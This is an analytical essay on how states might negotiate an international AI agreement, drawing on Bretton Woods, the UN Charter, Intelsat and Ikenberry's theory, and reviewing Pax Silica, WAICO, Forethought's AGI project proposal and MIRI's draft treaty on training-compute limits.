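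Governments have started to include AI companies in their discussions. At the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, leaders invited executives of frontier AI companies to join their talks, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Including them makes sense because they know things that officials don't, but it also gives a role in the talks to people whose products an agreement would restrict.

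An agreement is possible even though companies own the frontier models. Only a handful of companies can train these models, their data centres are large and hard to hide, and nearly all of them depend on the same few chipmakers. A determined government could regulate them more easily than it could regulate millions of farmers or drivers. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because neither the company nor its government can take a model back once it has been published.

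### A core of two

If no single state is dominant enough, the United States and China together might be. They hosted about 90% of the AI computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 data, and they make nearly all the leading models. White's and Keynes's teams set a precedent for this when they settled a text between themselves and then invited other countries to a conference.

In the 1940s, Britain was an ally that needed American money. It could bargain over the details, but it had to sign in the end. China doesn't depend on the United States in that way, so either government could refuse an agreement on AI, and each would have to prefer it to the status quo. The two governments have so far agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but they are far from a joint draft.

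Two countries would also struggle to make the text legitimate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Smaller states complained about the veto in 1945 and signed anyway, so their objections would probably not stop a deal that Washington and Beijing both wanted. Their objections would matter more for enforcement, which would need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and any country where companies might build data centres beyond the reach of the two powers.

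A US-China core is therefore the most complete substitute for a dominant founder, and also the least likely to form soon.

### Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile been building a coalition around the AI supply chain. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI depends on. ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026) names seven countries that signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, including the European Union, whose signature the European Commission announced in June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). A separate and vaguer text, the AI Opportunity Statement, lists 35 countries.

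Ten governments went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the seven founders on ITIF's list plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). In the declaration, they object to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers but do not mention China. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed it, although their companies ASML and TSMC are two of the tightest chokepoints in the supply chain.

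Pax Silica has the right members to make exclusion damaging, but it requires very little of them. The founding declaration is not binding, and it covers secure supply without addressing how capable or how well tested an AI system should be. Its funding is also modest. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, and Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had provided. The American share of the IMF was eleven times that amount, before adjusting for eighty years of inflation.

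The American government has considered making membership exclusive. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters saw in August, would tell the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not also belong to initiatives with conflicting expectations. The draft did not name China's new organisation, but an American official told Reuters the point was that countries "can't have it both ways". The letter had still not been sent later that month, according to The Next Web.

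The threat may not be very strong, because countries that only want to use AI could turn to Chinese models if they disappoint Washington. Saif Khan, who advised the US commerce secretary on technology, said in June that much of the rest of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

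Pax Silica would be more useful for governing AI if its members copied the link between the IMF and the World Bank. They could agree to supply large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspections and safety rules for the data centres that used them. That would give governments such as India or the Gulf states a reason to accept limits. It would not bring in China, which is already under chip controls and expects more of them. The coalition could therefore substitute for American dominance over most countries, but it has no obvious way to bring in a rival power that chooses to stay out, as the Soviet Union did in 1945.

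### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has used its own position to found an organization with a broader membership. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twelve of the founders are Asian, ten are African, and the others include Russia, Brazil and Cuba, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa and Kenya also signed. Nine more countries signed within about a month. Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

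The United States and nearly all its close allies stayed out of WAICO. India did not join either, as Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* points out. Its absence matters because China presents the organisation as a voice for developing countries. In August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

WAICO has few powers. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), it covers only civilian AI and has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, training officials, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None of the functions he lists would let it inspect a data centre or stop anyone from training a model. Members can leave with a year's notice.

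Its voting rules are surprisingly equal for an organisation with one obvious sponsor. The Council tries for consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 could carry a decision. China has no veto and gets no extra votes for paying more, whereas in the 1940s the United States insisted on a veto in the UN and on votes tied to contributions in the IMF. China's influence will come instead from hosting the headquarters and making the technology that many members hope to get.

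The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry confirmed that China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news site. Magliveras worries that an organisation that starts with three members could stay tiny for a while, although the problem looks temporary if other founders follow.

Countries have practical reasons to join WAICO. Cronin, in *How US can counter China's emerging tech trap*, notes that Indonesia usually avoids taking sides between Washington and Beijing but quickly endorsed WAICO. Chinese companies have invested heavily in Indonesia's largest online shops, and Huawei dominates its 5G network. Chinese state media report that China has also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Cronin sees this as growing dependence, but Indonesia's government may see it more as getting useful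 technology from the supplier that offers it.

A rival founder can do some of what the United States did in 1944. In the year after its first proposal in July 2025, China wrote a text, provided a home for the organisation and gathered signatures. But it did so by asking WAICO's members for little beyond annual contributions, whereas the IMF's members gave up some control over their exchange rates. China's offer could also shrink, since Beijing was considering in August whether to limit foreign access to its best models, according to the Reuters report.

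Competition between founders also makes it harder for either to impose strict rules. If Pax Silica required inspections in exchange for chips, some governments could turn to China, and if WAICO ever adopted demanding safety standards, its members could turn to American suppliers. The competition may help developing countries get better terms, but it will not help get them to accept limits unless Washington and Beijing agree on the same minimum conditions and both refuse to supply countries that reject them.

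## Why a dominant state would bind itself

By 1945 the United States could get most countries to accept its terms, but it also accepted limits on itself, which is harder to explain. It let other IMF members ration American goods, and it signed the UN Charter, whose ban on the use of force applied to the United States too.

The best-known explanation is from Ikenberry (2000), who argues in *After Victory* that a dominant state can gain from institutional binding, which means accepting rules that limit its own power in exchange for other states' lasting commitment to an order it favours. A country that wins a great war suddenly has far more power than any other. Weaker countries fear that it will dominate them or abandon them to their enemies, and they become more willing to commit themselves if it joins institutions that make both harder. Those institutions are difficult to leave, so the winner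 keeps much of what it likes about the order after its lead has shrunk.

### The winner's three choices

Ikenberry compares a victor's new power to a windfall. The victor can dominate, using its strength to win each dispute over who gets what; abandon the others and go home; or institutionalise, turning a temporary advantage into rules that others will accept for a long time. Roland (2003) notes in a review that Ikenberry's book deals with modern "non-predator states", so the argument does not cover a country that fought the war to dominate.

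The historian Stephen Wertheim doubts that the Americans rejected domination. In *Tomorrow, the World* (2020), he studies the experts the Council on Foreign Relations brought together to help the State Department plan the peace. *Roundtable XXIII-20* (Thompson, Falcone and colleagues, 2022) summarises his account, in which the fall of France in June 1940 was the turning point. By October the experts were calling for American "military and economic supremacy" everywhere outside the German sphere. In 1941 they imagined the United States and Britain running the postwar world together, and they took up a broader organisation only when they saw that this plan would not appeal to the American public. JSTOR Daily's *Origins of the UN* quotes Wertheim's view that Washington saw the UN as an "indispensable tool" of its leadership.

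Other historians have questioned how much this proves. William Hitchcock, in the same roundtable, asks what evidence shows that the Council's experts mattered, when Roosevelt and his officials were making the policy. Several reviewers point out that the United States demobilised quickly after 1945 and was reluctant to send troops back to Europe. Wertheim replies that the experts did influence postwar planning, and that "preponderant power" appeared as a goal in official documents by 1947. Del Pero (2021), reviewing *Tomorrow, the World*, finds it brilliant at times but "ultimately unconvincing".

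Ikenberry and Wertheim both think the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as it could, and the veto and the American share of IMF votes fit that description. They disagree mainly about whether the limits it did accept were meant to reassure foreign governments, as Ikenberry argues, or American voters, as Wertheim argues. Both audiences probably mattered, since the planners needed the support of the Senate as well as the allies.

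On either account, the limits in the wartime plans were light, and heavier commitments came later. Ikenberry counts the 1949 NATO alliance and the 1951 security treaty with Japan among the binding institutions, but officials planned neither during the war. The UN and Bretton Woods are therefore not precedents for a dominant AI power accepting heavy restrictions.

### What the weaker states feared

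A weak state takes a risk when it ties itself to a strong one. It also has a reason to wait, because it may get better terms in ten years if the strong state's lead shrinks. Ikenberry thinks weak states agree early because the strong one is dangerous now and institutions can reduce its returns to power, meaning what it gains from being stronger than others at a given moment. He compares these institutions to a constitution. A party can accept losing an election if the winners can't use their victory to stay in office for good.

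Glaser (2019) has a simpler explanation of why western Europeans allied with the United States. They needed protection from the Soviet Union, their other options were worse, and they did not believe the Americans had much interest in exploiting them. The United States was a democracy, and it had long been reluctant to get involved in European security. If this explanation is right, western Europeans had little need for institutions to reassure them.

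Glaser seems right about domination, but his evidence gives reason to fear abandonment. A country that has always preferred to stay out of Europe may well leave again. Ikenberry notes that European leaders had this worry in 1919, when they tried and failed to draw the United States into a security commitment.

### Promises in a crisis

A more damaging objection is that a strong state's promise to restrain itself may be worth very little. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised Ikenberry's book as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions can limit a dominant power. Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters from the next year, includes the core of his argument, which is that an institution can bind only weak states if strong states control it, and is too weak to bind strong states if they don't.

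Glaser argues that a strong state that breaks its word damages its reputation and weakens rules it may later want others to follow. But it will break its word anyway when enough is at stake, especially since governments tend to care more about present gains than later harm. Weak states most need the promise to hold in those cases, such as when their ally would rather abandon them than fight a major war.

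Schweller's examples include Suez in 1956, when the United States refused to support Britain and France, and Nixon's opening to China, on which he did not consult Japan. Glaser admits that these are not the best test, since they show Washington ignoring its allies' wishes rather than turning its power against them. He prefers the case of West Germany. After the war, Britain and France could have tried to bind a rearmed Germany through a purely European institution, but they did not trust one to restrain it and wanted American power on the continent instead.

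Robert Jervis replied that Schweller looks only at the moment of decision. By then, institutions may already have changed what a government wants and can do. Officials get used to working through them, and interest groups come to depend on them. The postwar trade agreement, GATT, lowered tariffs. This increased trade, gave more people a stake in keeping it open, and prepared the way for the World Trade Organization. Jervis thinks Germany has no nuclear weapons to turn to in a crisis largely because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. But he found Schweller more convincing about the United States, which is powerful and insulated enough to resist much of this influence.

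Schweller proposed a test: if Jervis is right, states should depart from the rules less often over time, even as the dominant state declines. If they depart more often, the institutions mostly reflected the dominant state's power. *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (Leeds, Mosley and colleagues, 2025), which introduces fifteen essays by scholars of international relations, provides some recent evidence. The essays on trade describe American tariffs as extreme in their disregard for global rules, but predict a return to a largely rules-based system because so many people gain from it, including Americans. The state that did most to write the trade rules is now breaking them, which favours Schweller on the question that matters most for AI, whether institutions restrain their strongest member.

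### How long the lead will last

Ikenberry argues that a leading state binds itself because it is "sitting on a declining power base", as Henry Nau quotes him in the exchange with Schweller. The state gives up some of what it could take today in return for lock-in, an arrangement so hard to leave that it outlasts the balance of power that produced it.

Some invented numbers, not Ikenberry's, show when this is a good trade. Suppose a leading state gains 10 a year if it dominates and 7 if it binds itself. Once its lead ends, it gets 2 a year without institutions and 5 with them. If the lead lasts T years out of 40, domination brings in 10T + 2(40 − T) and binding 7T + 5(40 − T), so binding is worth more if the lead lasts less than 20 years.

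| Years in the lead | Total if it dominates | Total if it binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 220 |
| 20 | 240 | 240 |
| 30 | 320 | 260 |
| 40 | 400 | 280 |

The impatience Glaser describes makes the trade less attractive. Without discounting, the leading state will bind itself only if it expects to lose its lead within 20 years. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, that threshold falls to about 11 years. The state must also believe that the institutions will last. If it sees only an even chance that they will still protect it after its decline, the threshold falls to about 13 years, even without discounting.

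For a long time the best evidence for lock-in came from the end of the Cold War. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that binding institutions had helped keep the Western alliances together after the Soviet threat disappeared. The alliances' survival shows that institutions can last after a shared threat is gone, but American power had not declined in the 1990s, so it does not show that they can last after the leading state weakens. Schweller also offered another explanation for the alliances' survival, which was that the other democracies had no reason to fear the United States.

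The decline of American power is a better test, and Ikenberry has grown more worried about it. In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, Ikenberry (2018) expected open markets and multilateral rules to outlast American dominance, because rising states, including China, wanted more say in the existing institutions and weren't trying to overthrow them. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) reconsidered his earlier book in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. By February 2026, when Maben (2026) interviewed him for *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, he thought a collapse had become more likely but still considered the institutions "very hard to kill". For example, the United States can't formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, and middle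 powers such as Canada and Japan have their own reasons to keep the institutions running.

His theory was about followers drifting away from an order that its leader wanted to keep, and did not cover the case where the leader itself no longer wanted the order it had locked in.

### Power gaps and democracies

Ikenberry uses two variables to explain why the settlement of 1945 went further than earlier ones. The first is the size of the power gap. A state that is far ahead can more easily give up some short-term gains, and weaker states are more eager to limit its power. The second is whether the states are democracies. Foreigners can see a democracy's debates and lobby its politicians, and its leaders find it harder to reverse a commitment on a whim.

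In 1815 Britain had a smaller lead than the United States later had, and most of its partners were monarchies. A proposed general guarantee of security failed because those governments could not make binding commitments. Ikenberry's clearest example is Tsar Alexander's personal and eccentric foreign policy. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, and he thinks a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure mostly on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. In 1945 the American lead was larger than ever, and the states that bound themselves most closely together were democracies.

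Three cases can't tell us much about two variables, and in none of them was the leading state both far ahead and undemocratic. The Soviet position in eastern Europe after 1945 comes close. Nau points out that the Soviet Union used institutions extensively there, and that its bloc broke up because the Soviet Union collapsed, not because its military alliance, the Warsaw Pact, failed first. An undemocratic leading state can therefore build institutions that last for decades. But the Warsaw Pact did little to protect its members from Moscow, which invaded two of them.

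Nau also objects that if the power gap and the kinds of states involved decide whether binding institutions appear, then those two factors explain most of the outcome, and the institutions are largely a result of them. This is discouraging for anyone drafting an AI agreement, who can change the institutions but not the states.

### If the lead were permanent

A government that expects to lead for all 40 years is in the last row of the table, where domination is worth 400 and binding itself is worth 280. Some people expect AI to produce such a lead. If AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, the country with the best systems could pull further ahead every year, and in that case it would have no decline to insure against.

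A large lead helps a state strike a bargain, but the state only wants one if it expects the lead to shrink. In 1945 the American lead was very large and certain to shrink once Europe and Japan had rebuilt. A state with a lead in AI, even a small one, might refuse to negotiate because it expected the lead to grow. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. It concludes that the United States may be less willing to trade away future influence if American dominance is increasing.

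A permanent lead in AI is far from certain, since the best Chinese models have stayed only months behind. But belief in such a lead is widespread in Washington, and it can stop a government from negotiating even if it is wrong.

### Not knowing who will win

A state may also want limits because it might lose. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 to a government, losing is worth 0, and a bound order is worth 60. If its chance of winning is p, racing is worth 100p, so it prefers the bound order whenever p is below 60%. (The bound order can be worth 60 to each of two rivals, and so 120 in total, because it spares them the costs and dangers of the race.)

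When the rivals agree about the odds, both will prefer these terms as long as neither has more than a 60% chance of winning. A favourite with a 75% chance would refuse them, but it might accept uneven terms. If the agreement were worth 80 to the favourite and 40 to the other side, both would do better than by racing, which is worth 75 and 25. Overconfidence is harder to deal with. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each will hold out for more than 70, so together they will demand more than 140 from an agreement worth only 120.

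This is a good reason to negotiate before it is clear who is winning. But a state that later pulls ahead could get 100 by breaking the agreement and only 60 by keeping it, and Glaser expects promises to fail in such cases. Rivals who sign an agreement because they are uncertain who will win need another reason to keep it once they know. Verification would help each side detect cheating early, but it would not by itself stop a country that was already far ahead from breaking the agreement.

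### Sabotage and a share of the gains

Even a government confident of winning might fear what others would do to stop it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats that other countries could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold equipment or sell it to China. Others could close their markets to American AI, ban their citizens from working on it, or threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

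In the table, a leader with a permanent lead loses 3 a year by binding itself, so binding would be the better choice if resistance would make it lose more than that. According to the note, the threats may not need to be very credible if the other countries are asking for little, since the United States would keep most of the control anyway.

But other countries are likely to threaten anything so drastic only if they think they are about to lose all power to whoever builds AGI. If Washington agrees, it will also think the prize is enormous and may put up with a lot of resistance. Threats could also push it to work faster and in greater secrecy. It isn't clear whether they would make Washington more or less willing to bind itself. Supply chain pressure looks more useful than the threat of attack, because the Netherlands or Japan could apply it gradually and withdraw it if Washington agreed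 to terms.

Benefit-sharing, which means promising other countries part of what AI earns, is a gentler way to reduce resistance. The note proposes reserving 10% of the project's equity for countries "in good standing", which include any country that agrees to stop training frontier models. They would split half of it equally and half by population. They would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

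Sharing the gains from AI could be cheap for the leading country if they were large enough. If AI made its economy ten times bigger, it could give away a tenth of the new total and still have nine times what it started with. That should appeal to a government that mainly wants to be rich, but less to one that wants to be stronger than its rivals. A promised share of the profits also wouldn't protect a poor country if the leader later stopped paying. Recipients could rely on the promise only if they held something the leader still needed.

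### Whose promises would others believe?

China is not a democracy, so on Ikenberry's theory other states should find its commitments less convincing. Ikenberry told Maben that Xi Jinping had put the security of the regime ahead of what international leadership requires, including the rule of law and an independent judiciary. Glaser goes further and argues that the theory of binding has almost no bearing on China. It explains how the United States reassured its allies, but China is outside those alliances and is now their target. This is a serious gap in the theory for AI, where an agreement between the United States and China matters most.

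But democracy doesn't determine which institutions a country joins. Ikenberry observes in a 2018 essay that China accepts many core institutions, including the UN and the IMF, while the United States has not ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Democracy matters more for whether outsiders can tell that a government is keeping its word. A promise from Beijing about what happens inside its data centres would need more inspection than one from a country with a free press and independent courts. China's acceptance of equal votes in its new AI organisation is weak evidence of whether it would bind itself, because that organisation can't restrict what China builds.

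American promises have also become harder to rely on. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the Trump administration has bypassed Congress's policies and undermined its powers, and compares the United States with seven countries where democracy has recently weakened, including Hungary, India and Türkiye. Leeds and colleagues write that without the constraints of democratic institutions, even a willing United States might find it hard to lead. Ikenberry said in the interview that other countries now know a president like Trump can return, because one already has. He thinks that to restore trust, Congress would have to limit what presidents can do by executive order and take back its role in tariffs and security.

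The checks that make a democracy's commitments believable can also prevent it from making any. In 1919, for example, the Senate rejected the League. A president who can ignore Congress may find it easier to sign an AI agreement, but foreign governments will know that the next president can drop it as easily. Polarisation makes such reversals more likely. Ikenberry expects that a president who returned to the older kind of American leadership might have only four or eight years before the "America First" party returned to power.

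The United States can therefore no longer take for granted a good rating on Ikenberry's second variable. Promises from both leading AI powers would need support from arrangements that work even when nobody trusts the government that made them.

### The Intelsat model

Forethought's preferred model for such an arrangement is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build one alone, and no other country was pressing it to share. It committed to an international system before consulting its partners or working out how the system would be run.

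The United States had several reasons. President Kennedy wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union in space, and his government hoped to bring American television and influence to developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own system, which would serve mainly rich countries. Finally, the United States needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Cold War rivalry and a practical need for cooperation thus provided much of the motive that fear of domination provides in Ikenberry's theory.

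In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European votes. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them indefinitely. In practice members made most decisions unanimously.

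The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and because the United States promised to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company.

The Intelsat arrangement nearly reverses Ikenberry's bargain, in which the leading state gives up some control today to keep a favourable order later. The United States gave up later control in return for speed and a dominant position at the start. It used the early years to settle the questions that mattered most to it, including the choice of satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poor countries and the American military better than AT&T's design. A leading state may care little about losing votes ten years later if it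 has already made the decisions that are hard to undo.

Forethought's 2026 note adapts this model to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included for their role in the chip supply chain. They would contract one or more companies to build AGI in a joint project and would ban frontier training outside it. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

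The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include what values to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With nine founders, any four could block a major decision, and so could the United States by itself.

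Voting rules would not stop the United States from seizing the project once it had AGI, so the note proposes physical and technical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for every data centre. If it proves technically feasible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could combine the parts.

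This is the best available answer to Schweller and Glaser, because it makes breaking the agreement physically difficult as well as embarrassing. It is incomplete, because the weights would be most exposed while the model was running, and half the data centres would be in the United States, where American forces could take them over and disable the switches. The other founders might be able to destroy the project's work, but that would not let them keep their share of it.

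China is the larger problem. The note excludes it from the founders on the assumption that Washington would not accept it. China would be encouraged to join later, and the note also excludes Taiwan from the founders to make that easier. Whether China joined or only stayed in good standing, it would have to give up training its own frontier models and depend on a project in which its main rival had most of the votes. If the race is uncertain, a country with a 40% chance of winning would want terms worth more to it than that chance, and a small shareholding with restricted access probably isn't worth that much. The plan makes more sense as a way for America's allies to bind America than as a way for America and China to bind each other.

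The draft treaty's timing may be wrong even for the allies. Like the agreements of 1964, the treaty is interim, and its members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Delay helped the Europeans in the 1960s because they expected to be stronger later. If AGI widens the American lead, delay would help the United States, and the allies would do better to insist on the permanent terms they want while the United States still needs their chips, machines and engineers.

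## The time available for drafting

America's allies can press for permanent terms early only if somebody has already worked out what those terms should be. The wartime planners had done that work, though hardly anyone was drafting for a good part of the five and a half years between the State Department's first committee and the signing of the UN Charter. People usually count this long lead time among the reasons for their success, but the planners had much less staffed time than calendar time. Calendar time is how long passes before governments need a text, and staffed time is the part of that period that officials with a mandate spend preparing one.

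### How the planners spent the war

The committee of December 1939 stopped work when France surrendered in June 1940. American officials then worried mostly about Germany taking French and Dutch colonies in the Americas. In February 1941 the department set up a research division with full-time economists and political scientists. No planning committee met again until February 1942, so about 20 of the 66 months passed without one.

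The pace changed when Welles's subcommittee on international organisation began meeting on 17 July 1942. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that it met 45 times in nine months and produced a first draft for Roosevelt in March 1943. (The department's minutes seem to show the 45 meetings taking eleven months.) If each meeting lasted three hours, which is a guess, the members met for 135 hours in total, less than four ordinary working weeks. Most of the work went into the papers they discussed. By 3 December 1942 the subcommittee's numbered documents had reached 123, about six a week.

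The members started from an outline by Eelco van Kleffens, the exiled Dutch foreign minister. Each was then to write his own plan within two weeks, and together they went through the League's covenant article by article. They had a provisional outline by late October and a draft constitution by early December. The design was sprawling and included an international police force, a refugees board and a committee on nutrition.

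More drafts followed in 1943. That August, Pasvolsky listed two drafts dated three days apart, a four-power declaration and a protocol for the war and the transition to peace (*The Secretary of State’s Special Assistant (Pasvolsky) to the Secretary of State*). Welles had to send Roosevelt the original version of one protocol because the shorter one the president wanted wasn't finished.

The plan Roosevelt approved took fifteen days to write. According to the notes to the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, a small group first met on 9 December 1943 and finished at its tenth meeting, on 23 December. Roosevelt had asked for the department's latest ideas over lunch on 21 December. Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent him the plan on 29 December, and he initialled it "OK FDR" on 3 February 1944, so approval took more than twice as long as drafting.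 The group could work this quickly because the department had already been arguing over the same choices for seventeen months.

### What repeated drafting achieved

Through repeated drafting, the planners reduced open questions to short lists of options, so Roosevelt could choose without reading the papers behind each one. In the spring of 1942 they still disagreed about whether to have an organisation of all nations or a small council of great powers, and Welles proposed combining the two. By December 1943 they had settled that question, and their plan listed alternatives for most of the others, many of them in square brackets. The four great powers might sit on the council alone, with three other members, or with as many as eleven. Enforcement might need the votes of all four or of only three, and if three were enough, the plan gave three versions of what a dissenting power would be obliged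 to do.

Drafting also trained the people who later negotiated. Every member of Welles's subcommittee except Welles and Shotwell played a prominent part at Dumbarton Oaks. At a meeting in San Francisco, according to informal notes the US State Department later published, Pasvolsky explained to the British, Soviet and Chinese delegations why the Americans wanted to delete a phrase about regional military subcommittees. Probably few people in the room knew the text as well as he did. Welles had also brought members of Congress onto his committees in 1942, including Tom Connally, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Connally was later a delegate at San Francisco and argued for the Charter in the Senate.

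Finally, the American draft became the default. It was by far the most complete of the texts at Dumbarton Oaks, and the negotiators unofficially used it as their frame of reference. At San Francisco the Big Four's working paper was a list of amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, so anyone who wanted something different had to argue for a change. The Big Four's power to block amendments also helped preserve the proposals.

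Drafting was less useful for settling what another great power would accept. Under the December 1943 plan, no member of the council could vote on a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union rejected this rule at Dumbarton Oaks, and the leaders had to settle the matter themselves at Yalta. More American committee work would have done little to resolve the disagreement.

### How drafts went stale

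The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, twenty days after delegates signed the Charter. Almost nobody at San Francisco had known about the bomb. The Charter's enforcement articles provide for the Security Council to borrow troops and aircraft from member states, and contain nothing about weapons that can destroy a city in one attack. John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the American delegation and later secretary of state, complained in 1953 that the Charter had been obsolete before it came into force.

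Dulles was too harsh on the Charter. It gave UN organs general powers, so the General Assembly could use its first resolution, in January 1946, to set up a commission on atomic energy. The commission failed because the Americans and Soviets disagreed about the Baruch Plan, not because the Charter lacked a clause on atomic energy.

Political assumptions held up less well. Hull told Roosevelt that the entire plan depended on the four major powers keeping the peace with one another and cooperating, and on each maintaining forces and using them against aggressors. The cooperation was largely over within three years. Drafts could also lose their sponsor. Welles wanted strong regional councils, a UN force and international supervision of all colonies, but he resigned in 1943 and Roosevelt gradually moved away from all three ideas.

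In an early draft, the provisions on an institution's organs and voting may last for decades, but those that depend on a particular technology or on good relations between particular governments may be out of date by the time anyone signs it.

### How long AI may leave

Nobody knows when governments will need an AI agreement. The usual proxy is the date when AI systems can do AI research without human help, since progress might then become too fast for diplomats to follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for this milestone range from 2028 to 2033, between one and seven years from December 2026. Each median is the date by which the expert sees a 50% chance of the milestone being reached, so each thinks it could easily come sooner or later.

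The timelines developers gave in 2025 varied at least as widely. Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel laureate by late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set March 2028 as the company's goal for a fully automated AI researcher. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI in five to ten years. They were describing somewhat different milestones, and companies have commercial reasons to promise fast progress. Their employees, however, seem to take the shorter timelines seriously. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

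The wartime record is a rough guide to how much can be done in these periods. The plan of December 1943 came seventeen months after Welles's subcommittee first met, and the UN Charter was signed eighteen months after that. If Washington and Beijing started staffed work today and kept the same pace, they would have a comparable plan in May 2028 and a signed agreement in November 2029. That would be too late under the shortest forecasts but would leave time to spare under the longest.

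They have not started. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the United States nor China has a mature system for governing frontier AI as a matter of national security, and suggests that this may hold up the talks sooner than mistrust does. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for both governments to send senior officials together with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled without that pairing. IFP recommends using the new dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly. If the governments took that advice, their staff would spend more time on preparation, even if the schedule stayed the same.

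### The drafts that exist

The fullest draft comes from outside government, from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The drafters want a text ready when world leaders decide to act. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

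MIRI's *Summary* goes through its fifteen articles. The main limits apply to training, and count the total number of operations (FLOP) a developer uses:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval, and inspectors could monitor the run and pause it.
- Above 10²⁴, the agreement would ban training altogether. For post-training, which means further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³.

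These limits are strict. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed maximum.

Verification would rely mostly on hardware. Governments would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and a technical body would check what the chips were doing. The agreement also restricts some research, such as work on training general-purpose systems with much less compute. Those limits would be harder to verify, and the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies. A member could leave with twelve months' notice. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

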